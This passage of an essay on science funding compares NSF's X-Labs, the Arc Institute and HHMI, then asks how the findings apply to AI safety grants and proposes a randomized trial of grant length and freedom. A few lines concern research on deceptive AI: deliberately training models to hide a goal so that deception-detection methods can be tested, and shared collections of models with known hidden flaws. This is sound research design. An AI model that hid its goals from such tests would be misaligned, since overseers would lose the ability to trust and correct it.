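NSF wants the labs to be independent of universities and other parent institutions. Each lab must control its own hiring, spending, research direction and intellectual property, and its leaders should be able to make decisions in days instead of weeks. A university may host a team during the planning phase, but the team is supposed to have its own governance by the time the main funding starts. The University of Colorado Boulder wouldn't control a lab it helped start, but it has been running internal competitions to choose its proposals because it can submit at most two per topic.

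Under NSF's original call for proposals, each team negotiates a list of milestones and receives money for each one only after NSF accepts that it is complete. During the planning phase, payments should arrive roughly every three months. If a team divided the maximum of $1.5 million into four equal payments, it would have to cover $375,000 of work before the first one arrived. On the same schedule, a full lab with $50 million a year could spend $12.5 million before it received anything. Teams may be able to reduce this upfront spending by negotiating an early milestone, but the arrangement favors those with a rich host or other donors.

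Ruiz (2026), in *A New Model for Science Funding*, interviewed the two NSF officials in charge, Erwin Gianchandani and Adam Russell. Russell wanted a way to bet on teams instead of projects. Watney used almost the same phrase in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, which the blog reallyducksoup (2026) reposted. The idea resembles HHMI's "people, not projects", except that an X-Lab has to keep to its mission, while an HHMI investigator can switch to a different disease without asking. NSF will also review a lab's milestones after two or three years, whereas a typical first term for HHMI investigators in the 1990s lasted at least five.

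By Manso's reasoning, these terms should discourage exploration, because NSF withholds money after early failure and guarantees none beyond the current phase. That may matter less for X-Labs than for basic research. A team building a better quantum sensor can measure its progress every few months, so NSF should be able to tell a promising failure from a hopeless one. Labs can also change their technical approach without a parent institution's approval and ask NSF to renegotiate milestones. If NSF refuses too often, teams will probably propose milestones they already know how to meet.

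Watney's op-ed suggested that the money could go either to university-linked institutes such as Arc or to independent teams with a focused mission. NSF's final rules fit the independent teams much better, because they exclude proposals to advance several lines of research without one defined mission, which is roughly how Arc works. A team from Arc could apply to build a single technology, but it would have to become independent of the institute.

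Gianchandani's office has also left important decisions for later. R&D World's *NSF’s $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* reported in July 2026 that the agency hadn't written the criteria for choosing which teams advance to full funding. NSF had also softened its test of independence into an overall assessment, so a team could meet every listed condition and still fail. Flexible rules make sense for an unfamiliar kind of organization, but applicants can't plan for criteria NSF hasn't written, and the agency will find it harder to defend its choices if it writes them after meeting the candidates.

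### Objections to independent institutes

Pierre Azoulay, a prominent skeptic who co-wrote the HHMI study, questioned in a *Science* essay whether the government should pay to expand independent labs. According to Pacheco-Torgal (2026), he warns that institutes with block funding replace one bureaucracy with another and concentrate power in their leaders. Grants let scientists move between institutions and apply to several funders, and they support the graduate training on which future research depends.

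This is consistent with Azoulay's earlier work. HHMI investigators stay at universities, train students and can also apply for NIH grants, so a disagreement with HHMI doesn't have to end a line of research. A scientist on the staff of an FRO has much less protection from a director who dislikes an idea. Correa cites the HHMI study in support of X-Labs, but its subjects were individuals who chose their own topics, so it provides little evidence about salaried teams with a fixed goal.

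Watney would answer that dependence on students is part of the problem, because students and postdoctoral researchers leave after a few years and take their skills with them. X-Labs would instead employ permanent engineers and technicians. Both points seem right. A handful of labs without students won't harm graduate education, but moving a large share of research money into them might.

Other critics worry about the budget. Buntz (2026), in *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough’*, noted that the announcement came as NSF faced a proposed cut of 55% to its core funding. Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, welcomed the program but told The Scientist she hoped it wouldn't "cannibalize" money for basic science. Correa replies that the money comes from NSF's technology directorate, not the divisions that award most research grants,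 and amounts to about 2% of the agency's research budget. That answers the charge that NSF is taking money from its grant programs, but leaves open whether $150 million a year would do more good in the directorate's other programs than in X-Labs.

### Arc's terms

The biochemist Silvana Konermann, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison founded the Arc Institute in 2021. Their founding statement cites the Fast Grants survey as a sign that project-based funding may keep scientists from pursuing their best ideas. Arc describes its approach as "betting on people rather than specific project ideas".

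Arc's main appointment resembles HHMI's, but Arc's Core Investigators work together in one building, while HHMI's are spread across the country. Unlike HHMI, Arc pays for the whole laboratory, so its scientists shouldn't need other grants. Arc also has three smaller programs for younger scientists and faculty at Stanford, the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF).

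| Program | For whom | Money | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Investigators | Heads of laboratories at Arc | A guaranteed budget for up to 18 people | Eight years, renewable |
| Science Fellows | Scientists who have just finished a doctorate | Full funding for a small group | Five years |
| Innovation Investigators | Faculty at the three partner universities | $1 million, at $200,000 a year | Five years, renewable |
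| Ignite Awards | Faculty at the three partner universities | $100,000 | A single payment |

The terms come from the Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigators*, its *Arc Innovation Investigators* and an announcement it made in 2025. In autumn 2025, Arc had nine Core Investigators and three Science Fellows. It added seven Innovation Investigators and gave 15 Ignite Awards that season.

The evidence from Europe and Japan suggests that security helps scientists most early in their careers. If so, Arc may get more from its Science Fellows than from established professors. New PhDs normally spend several years as postdoctoral researchers in someone else's laboratory before choosing their own topic, and the fellowship lets them skip that stage. Fellows are also a riskier choice for Arc, because a panel has much less of a record to judge.

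Arc's donors have made similarly long commitments. An institute can't credibly promise a scientist eight years of support if its donors decide every year whether to continue. Arc's founding donors pledged about $650 million. Good Ventures' *Arc Institute — General Support* (2022) records a $24 million grant over eight years from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation. That $3 million a year would cover 15 Innovation Investigators, although Arc can spend it on anything.

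### Technology centers

Arc also pursues some fixed goals through its Technology Centers, whose permanent staff invent, improve and compare research tools. The centers are somewhat like FROs, but have no end date. Arc's founders, like advocates of FROs, complain that universities reward novelty and offer few careers to people who make tools reliable. Two of the centers develop better laboratory models of human disease, because treatments that work in rodents often fail in people.

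Core Investigators bring biological questions to the centers, and the centers test new tools on those questions. This could fix a weakness of FROs, which may spend years on a tool that few biologists turn out to want. But a permanent center can drift, because it has no deadline for deciding whether it was worth the money. Arc has since adopted some institute-wide goals, including building a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change, so the institute is less purely person-based than its Core Investigators' terms suggest.

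### Arc's results so far

Arc scientists have produced some prominent work. In 2024 Hsu's laboratory described an enzyme system, found in bacterial "jumping genes", that biologists can program to insert, flip or remove long stretches of DNA. In 2025 Arc and its collaborators released Evo 2, an AI model trained on trillions of letters of DNA from all domains of life. That year a team led by Brian Hie, a Stanford professor and Arc Innovation Investigator, used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked.

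These would be good results for any young institute, but Arc selected people who were likely to do well anywhere. The 2025 announcement, for example, credits Katrin Svensson's laboratory at Stanford, which had just joined the program, with discovering a natural molecule that suppresses appetite in animals. It also credits Andrew Yang's laboratory at UCSF with showing that the barrier between the blood and the brain lets through much more than biologists had thought. Both laboratories made these discoveries before Arc funded them. If they make equally good discoveries over the next five years, that will show that Arc chose well, but not that its support made a difference.

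Arc's share of a paper's funding is also hard to determine. Suppose an Innovation Investigator runs a laboratory on $2 million a year, of which Arc provides $200,000, and publishes ten papers a year that all acknowledge Arc. Dividing Arc's $200,000 by the ten papers would suggest that each cost $20,000, when the laboratory actually spent $200,000 per paper. Evo 2 is also hard to attribute because Arc developed it with university partners and the chipmaker Nvidia, whose computing resources were essential. Core Investigators' papers are easier to attribute because Arc funds their laboratories in full.

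Arc is also young. HHMI investigators took four or five years to outperform the prize winners, and many of Arc's scientists haven't had that long. The first eight-year terms can't end before late 2029, so nobody yet knows what Arc will reward in its renewal decisions. Investigators who expect the institute to count their papers in year eight will probably start choosing safer projects well before then.

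### Comparisons that could work

Arc has too few Core Investigators and rejected finalists for the obvious comparison between the two groups to be reliable. If output varies as much as it did in the HHMI study, the Arc group would have to publish about 2.3 times as many top papers for a comparison of nine investigators with nine finalists to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two of the nine investigators, Hsu and Konermann, also founded the institute, so no finalist could have taken their places.

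A lottery among finalists would work better for the Innovation Investigator program. Arc could draw seven winners a year from 14 finalists. Winners and losers would both keep their existing university laboratories, so a move to a new building wouldn't affect the comparison. It would still take about 12 yearly rounds to reach the 85 scientists per group needed to detect a 43% increase in top papers, and $200,000 a year may have a smaller effect.

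A trial of Ignite Awards could reach its required size about twice as fast, since there are 15 awards a year. A single payment of $100,000 is unlikely to change a laboratory's total output much, but it might well determine whether the laboratory tries a particular idea. Arc could record each finalist's idea in advance and check three years later who had tested it, and whether it had worked or attracted a larger grant. If most of the finalists who didn't win had tested their ideas anyway, the awards would make little difference.

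Arc could also use a lottery to measure the value of the Technology Centers separately from that of the money. When more laboratories want a center's help than it can serve, Arc could set the order at random. It could then compare the laboratories at the front of the queue with those still waiting, since all of them would have the same funding.

A test of focused research organizations (FROs) would have to compare problems, because the funder chooses a problem before it hires anyone. A panel could pick technical bottlenecks that seemed equally promising, then assign some by lottery to FROs and the rest to groups of laboratories with ordinary grants worth the same in total. The panel would set a target for each bottleneck in advance, such as a cost per sample, and outside laboratories would test whether anyone had reached it. Watney told Zhang he thought NSF was open to treating its program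 as an experiment and asking whether the program's labs do better than traditional grants would have.

NSF may soon have staff who could run such a trial. The White House's *Science* (2026), a report on federal research policy, recommends more flexible grants and new mission-driven research organizations. In response, NSF said in October 2026 that it would set up an Office of Metascience to study new ways of reviewing and funding research, and that it would publish its experiments and findings.

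But a full trial of FROs would be very expensive. If FROs solved 60% of their problems and grants solved 30%, the funder would need about 42 problems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $30 million per problem, that comes to roughly $2.5 billion, more than NSF plans to spend on X-Labs in ten years. NSF can afford only 5 to 25 labs, so it will have to rely on cruder evidence. For instance, NSF could ask specialists before each lab starts how likely anyone is to reach the target within six years, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

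## Which findings carry over to AI safety grants?

The case for letting researchers change direction probably carries over to AI safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, but the case for very long grants is weaker there. Many of the researchers are new, it is hard to tell whether their work has reduced any risk, and AI may change a great deal before a seven-year grant ends. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ways to fund this research, so any conclusion about what would work must be inferred from other fields, from theory and from the funders' terms.

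### How safety funders award money

Most of the large safety funders choose projects or organizations, and their grants tend to be short. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest. Its technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a notice for trainee grantmakers. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $8–10 million on a recent call for work that could improve high-stakes decisions, and it judged each proposal on its chance of success and its impact if it succeeded. Its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, also funds projects and is open to individuals.

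The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, which governments, companies and charities fund together. AISI asks applicants for objectives, methods, deliverables and a timeline, according to its *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. In the first round, it received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each. Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their proposals with an AISI adviser, who had no vote on the final panel.

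Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, comes closest to funding people. It gives AI2050 fellowships to named researchers, but its staff assess both candidates and proposals, according to its job notice *Associate, AI2050*. The philosopher David Danks, for example, won $1 million over three years to study how AI may change human values, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *David Danks Awarded AI2050 Senior Fellowship* (2026). Schmidt Sciences also offers project grants of one to three years, some above $5 million, under *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*.

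The AI2050 fellowships grew from two years to three, but each fellow's yearly budget did not increase. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised 25 fellows a total of up to $12 million over two years, or about $240,000 a year each. The next 28 fellows received a total of more than $18 million over three years, or about $215,000 a year each (Harvard SEAS, 2025).

Smaller and newer applicants have depended more on two other sources. The Long-Term Future Fund made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which housed it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants in yearly rounds, mainly for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to fund.

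| Funder | What it selects | Length | Size | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (high-stakes decisions call) | Projects | Six months to two years | Typically $100,000–$1 million | A new grant decision |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed 2026) | Individuals and small projects | Often short, such as a six-month stipend | About $43,000 on average | A new application |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organizations | One yearly round at a time | $20–40 million for all 2026 grants together | A new application, partly to new judges |
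| Alignment Project | Proposals with deliverables | 6–24 months, or 4–6 if AISI pays directly | £50,000–£1 million | Extra money possible, not guaranteed |
| AI2050 | Researchers with a named project | Three years | $1 million for senior fellows, perhaps $520,000 for early-career ones | Fixed term |

The early-career figure is an estimate that assumes each of the seven senior fellows in 2025 received $1 million.

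EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which will typically make grants below $150,000. EA Funds describes this funding as "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to achieve little, but a few to achieve enough to make up for the rest. In Manso's theory, researchers explore if they can expect more support after a first failure. EA Funds accepts that most of its grants will fail, but it does not promise recipients that support.

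Some of the old fund's managers now also work through a platform called Lightcone Commons. Evaluators there rank projects, and each donor decides which evaluators to trust and how much, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A donor who trusts one enthusiastic evaluator can therefore back a project that the others dislike, much like with a golden ticket. The first round is expected to distribute $15–25 million, with later rounds about every three months.

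### What funders know about their past grants

Safety funders have published little about which of their grants worked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant. AISI checks final reports against the agreed outcomes, which shows whether a team delivered what it promised but not whether the result was important. A departing chair of the Long-Term Future Fund discussed its history and impact in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*.

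Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund, but explained in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it couldn't apply that evaluation to the fund's successor, which has a different team and scope. The old fund's managers also attribute its record mostly to the judgment of particular people. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports with impact assessments, so the new fund should eventually have its own record.

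The old fund's files could support a better study. According to a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023), the fund was unsure in 2023 how much money it would have, so it put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants it would otherwise have made. A researcher could compare those applicants with people who received similar ratings when the fund had more money. If few of the applicants on hold found money elsewhere, the comparison would show roughly what a small safety grant changes. It would be less useful for deciding between funding people and funding projects, because both groups applied for the same kind of grant.

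### Applicants with short records

HHMI mostly chose biologists who had run their own laboratories for several years and had already published highly cited papers. Many applicants for safety grants have done little or no independent research. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told applicants that career changers could apply but were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work in the field. The Long-Term Future Fund was more willing to back beginners, but with much smaller grants.

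A long award is a worse bet when the applicant has a short record. As an invented example, suppose one in ten applicants would do outstanding work. Among experienced applicants, a panel funds 70% of the outstanding ones and 10% of the others, so 44% of its awards go to outstanding people. Among newcomers, it funds only 40% of the outstanding ones and 20% of the others, so that share falls to 18%.

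The panel could fund the newcomers for six months and then judge them again. If its second judgment is as accurate as its judgment of experienced applicants, 61% of the people it keeps funding will be outstanding. A short first grant followed by a longer one therefore suits newcomers better than an immediate five-year award.

But the early review could also push junior researchers towards low-risk work. The evidence from Europe and Japan suggests that security helps them most, and panels also find them hardest to judge. A funder could reduce this conflict by judging the first six months on the quality of the question, the test and the reasoning, even if the idea failed. HHMI investigators had the impression that their first review worked somewhat like this.

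Some newcomers to AI safety are eminent in other fields. The Alignment Project's winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI. Their records are good evidence of their ability, but weaker evidence that they will do good safety work. Research on other scientists found that their papers tend to have less impact when the topic is far from their earlier work. HHMI investigators mostly moved to neighboring topics, so their success doesn't show that an eminent researcher from a distant field will do equally well.

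### Citations and reduced risk

Even a perfect replication of the HHMI study in AI safety could mislead if it measured success by citations. A technique that helps a model follow instructions might be widely cited because it makes the model more useful, whether or not it makes the model safer. A careful demonstration that a popular safety method doesn't work might get few citations, even if it kept several companies from relying on that method.

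Some output from AI safety grants doesn't appear in journals. AISI accepts code, prototypes and services as deliverables. EA Funds expects to keep some grants private when publicity could interfere with the work. A citation count would miss most of this, and would probably favor academics over people who build tools or advise governments.

Funders could use measures that are closer to their aims than the number of top-1% papers. To assess a method for detecting deception, outsiders could train models to hide a particular goal and see how often the method finds it. For a policy proposal, they could ask officials whether it influenced a decision. Both measures would be imperfect. For example, future AI systems may behave differently from the test models.

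A flop in the HHMI study was only a poorly cited paper, but a failed safety project can do harm, for example by giving a company false confidence in a dangerous model or by publishing a technique that helps attackers. Suppose that in Manso's two-period example each failure of the new method does some harm. Starting with the new method raises the expected number of successes by only 0.025, and it fails in the first period 65% of the time. Harm equal to about 4% of the value of a success would cancel the advantage:

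0.025 / 0.65 = 0.038

The figure depends on the odds in the example, but the same reasoning applies to real grants. A funder should check what could go wrong both before and after it rewards risk-taking.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a safety funder, lets about 20 people make quick "speculation grants" from a combined budget of around $10 million, and raises a person's budget if judges later value their grants highly. This resembles the large reward for later success in Manso's scheme. A commenter on the announcement imagined a grant that would do more harm than good on average but had a 10% chance of looking far better than all the others combined. Someone rewarded mainly for successes might approve it anyway. The fund could correct this by cutting people's budgets after harmful grants by as much as it raises them after good ones.

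### When the grant is the job

Myers and Tham found that longer grants barely changed professors' interest in risky work, but this may not apply to many safety researchers. The professors had salaries and, on average, substantial guaranteed research funding. Someone living on a six-month stipend, like one listed among the Long-Term Future Fund's borderline applications, may have neither.

Grant length probably matters more to independent safety researchers than to the professors in Myers and Tham's survey. Longer grants had less effect on the professors without tenure, which most safety researchers also lack, but a longer grant doesn't delay a professor's tenure decision. For an independent researcher, the grant is the job, so a longer one directly postpones the search for another. That makes it more like gaining tenure than like a longer grant for a professor.

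Slow decisions add to the insecurity. A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, so an organization with a six-month grant could apply for another on the first day of that grant and still run out of money before hearing back. The fund's speculation grants partly solve this, since most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. Individuals can't apply unless an established organization agrees to administer the money. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get funding in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job.

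The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports, and can demand part of the money back if a project isn't finished. AISI ends the grant if the lead researcher moves to another university. These rules protect public money, but they put more of the risk on the researcher and the host institution.

Safety funders would also find it harder to make a credible long-term promise. The Long-Term Future Fund has closed, and Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely. These changes give researchers reason to doubt that a funder will still be there to reward them in four years, though they don't mean that any of these funders broke a promise to a grantee.

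A funder's promise of long-term funding would be more believable if the funder set aside the whole sum at the start. Funders can make long commitments. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Coefficient Giving's spending, pledged eight years of support to the Arc Institute.

Giving grantees a few months of funding after a grant isn't renewed would cost less than making the grant longer. A fund with $3 million could make 30 one-year grants of $100,000. If it renewed 60% of them and promised everyone else three more months of funding, or $25,000, the promise would cost an average of $10,000 per grant, and the fund could still make 27 grants. Ederer and Manso's evidence that severance helps was uncertain, so a funder would need to check whether the promise changed what people worked on. The money would at least give people who weren't renewed time to find another job.

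### Companies as the alternative

A biologist who won an HHMI appointment had few better places to do the same research. But a strong safety researcher can often join an AI company that pays far more than a grant and has computing power and models that outsiders can't use. Grant applicants therefore include people who couldn't get such a job and people who turned one down because they wanted independence. A funder that compares its grantees with company researchers would have trouble separating the effect of the grant from these existing differences between the two groups.

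Access may also matter more than the terms of the award. A researcher who wants to study how a leading model reasons may need access to its internals, which ten years of salary wouldn't provide. Amazon contributed £5 million in cloud computing credits to the Alignment Project, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). That is about £83,000 each if divided evenly among 60 projects. AI2050 also provides money for exceptional computing needs, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn assistant professor named AI early career fellow* (2025).

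Computing power is easy to waste and may cost more than the researcher's salary, so a plan is useful even in a person-based award. A funder could guarantee the salary without asking for a fixed topic, then review requests for large experiments separately. HHMI does something similar with expensive equipment.

Independence is a good reason to fund people outside companies, because some of the most useful research may show that a company's product is unsafe. But the funders aren't always independent of those companies. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also belong to the project's coalition. A researcher with several years of guaranteed money from another source could criticize these companies more easily than one who needs the coalition's approval next year.

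### How much time is left

Safety funders may not have the four or five years that HHMI investigators took to pull ahead of their peers. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months from now.

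Fast progress weakens one of the main arguments for exploration, which is that a success can be used again. If only one period remains in the two-period example, the new method yields an expected 0.35 successes and the known method 0.5, so the scientist should use the known method, however secure the grant is.

A funder is more likely to be unsure whether a second period will count. Let s be the chance that it does. Starting with the new method yields 0.35 + 0.675s expected successes, and using the known one throughout yields 0.5 + 0.5s. The new method is the better start only if

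0.175s > 0.15

which means that s must be above about 86%. If there is a one-in-five chance that events will make the second period's results useless, the advantage of exploring disappears.

But a period in the model is the time needed to test an idea, which is often shorter in AI than in biology. The 15 months before OpenAI's target leave room for one year-long test or five three-month tests. With five periods, a new idea needs only about a one-in-six chance of working to be worth trying first, so the argument against exploration is strongest for projects with slow tests. AI tools that speed up safety experiments would allow more tests, although they may also speed up the work that makes safety urgent.

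Exploring can also be the better choice even if only one period remains. The example treats a success with the known method as equal to a success with the new one, but existing safety methods may keep improving and still not be good enough for much more capable AI. Suppose there is a chance w that known methods will suffice, and that a working new method would suffice in any case. The known method is then worth 0.5w and the new one 0.35, so exploring is better if w is below 70%. People who disagree about whether to fund exploratory safety work may be disagreeing about w, and the HHMI study can't settle that.

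March 2028 is also a company's target, and AI safety research won't necessarily end when the company meets it. If AI systems take over much of the research, people may still need to decide which questions matter and whether to believe the answers. A half-finished idea could become more valuable if thousands of AI systems can then develop it. But a plan written in 2026 to study a particular model may be of little use by 2028.

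For a funder, this favors flexibility over length. A three-year fellowship that started in autumn 2026 would end about a year and a half after OpenAI's target date, and a seven-year award would end in 2033. Both can make sense if the researcher can switch topics when circumstances change, but a detailed three-year plan is harder to defend. The funder could also agree in advance to reconsider everyone's work if a particular event occurs, such as AI systems completing most research tasks unaided. This should discourage exploration less than an ordinary early review, because it wouldn't depend on whether the researcher's own project had failed.

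### Matching the award to the problem

Long person-based awards are most promising for established researchers on problems that nobody knows how to divide into milestones. Two examples are how people could supervise a system that is better than they are at the task they are checking, and what it would mean for an AI to have stable goals. A two-year plan for either would mostly be guesswork, and a researcher may have to abandon several approaches. Bergemann and Morris are working on another such problem, a general framework for balancing safety and capability. The best case for funding established researchers this way is that they have already shown good judgment and could change direction sooner than a committee could write a new call for proposals. The case is much weaker for someone whose only evidence of judgment is a good interview.

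Short project grants suit questions with a clear test. Alignment Project winners Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, for example, will test whether a different way of training AI models makes the outcome more predictable. They can try it at a useful scale and compare the results with the theory. Short grants also suit replications and searches for flaws in a proposed safety method, and newcomers can use this work to build a record. UK AISI says its smaller program for such work, the Challenge Fund, offers up to £200,000 per project.

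A fellowship can also pay for well-defined work. According to ELLIS (2026), Francis Bach, a 2026 AI2050 senior fellow, plans to build a system that checks AI agents' actions against explicit safety rules. That project could have intermediate tests, so it depends less on open-ended funding than a search for a new theory would.

Focused research organizations (FROs) are best for building a defined tool that needs many specialists. One example would be a secure facility where outside researchers could examine a company's most capable models without being able to copy them. It would need security engineers, lawyers, interpretability researchers and software to work together, and a failure in any part could make it unusable. A large, shared collection of models with known hidden flaws would also suit an FRO, because many laboratories could test their methods on it but none would get much credit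 for maintaining it.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most FRO-like of the winners AISI described. It is trying to build one system, Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The team trains the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own. Another part tracks where information came from and how far to trust it. These parts have to work together, so a single team makes sense. But LawZero's goal, a safe and capable AI design, is hard to specify in advance, unlike an FRO's, and it has not announced an end date. The project also includes a good deal of basic research, so the team is more likely to have to change its approach.

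Coefficient Giving and EA Funds both want to help start new organizations. EA Funds argues that safety philanthropy will soon have far more money than groups can use. That is a reason to fund founders, but it doesn't show that the new groups should be FROs. If a new FRO started in January 2027 and spent a year recruiting, it would have about three months at full staff before OpenAI's target date. Funders who expect rapid change could instead pay an existing organization to take on the goal and deliver a usable version of the tool every few months.

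AI may weaken the case for FROs in another way. If AI agents can do much of the engineering, a three-person university lab might build what once required a team of 20. The strongest remaining reason for a dedicated organization would then be work that depends on trust, physical equipment or agreements with companies.

### A trial of length and freedom

A funder could test two grant terms at once without refusing money to anyone it would normally support. It would first choose 120 people who merited a grant, then assign them by lottery to four groups of 30.

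| | Six months, then reapply | Two years guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deliverables | 30 people | 30 people |
| Free to change topic | 30 people | 30 people |

Everyone would receive money at the same rate and have the same access to models and computing power. The funder could measure the effect of grant length by comparing the two columns and the effect of freedom by comparing the two rows, with 60 people on each side. It should compare people by the group they were assigned to, including anyone who left for a company, because the grant terms might have led them to leave.

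Before the lottery, each person would list the ideas they might pursue, and outside experts would rate each idea's chance of success, value if it worked and potential for harm. After a year, judges who didn't know the group assignments would check which ideas people had seriously tested. If 30% of people on one set of terms tested a long shot and 55% on the other did, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably miss a smaller difference, and it would be too small to show reliably whether freedom works better when combined with a longer grant.

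After two years, the funder could check whether developers had adopted the work, whether independent tests had confirmed it, and whether it had done any harm. If one group tried more long shots but produced nothing useful, that would be a reason not to reward risk for its own sake. Big successes would be too rare to compare, so the funder would learn more about researchers' choices than about breakthroughs.

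At $100,000 per person per year, the trial would cost between $15 million and $24 million, depending on how many people on six-month grants won renewal. That is 10% to 16% of what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team awarded in 2025, and most of the money would go to people the funder wanted to support anyway. The Transformative AI Fund couldn't run the trial alone, because its seed grant of about $1 million would cover only ten people for a year. If a large funder or a coalition began the trial in early 2027, it would know by early 2028 whether guaranteed time or freedom had led people to test bolder ideas.
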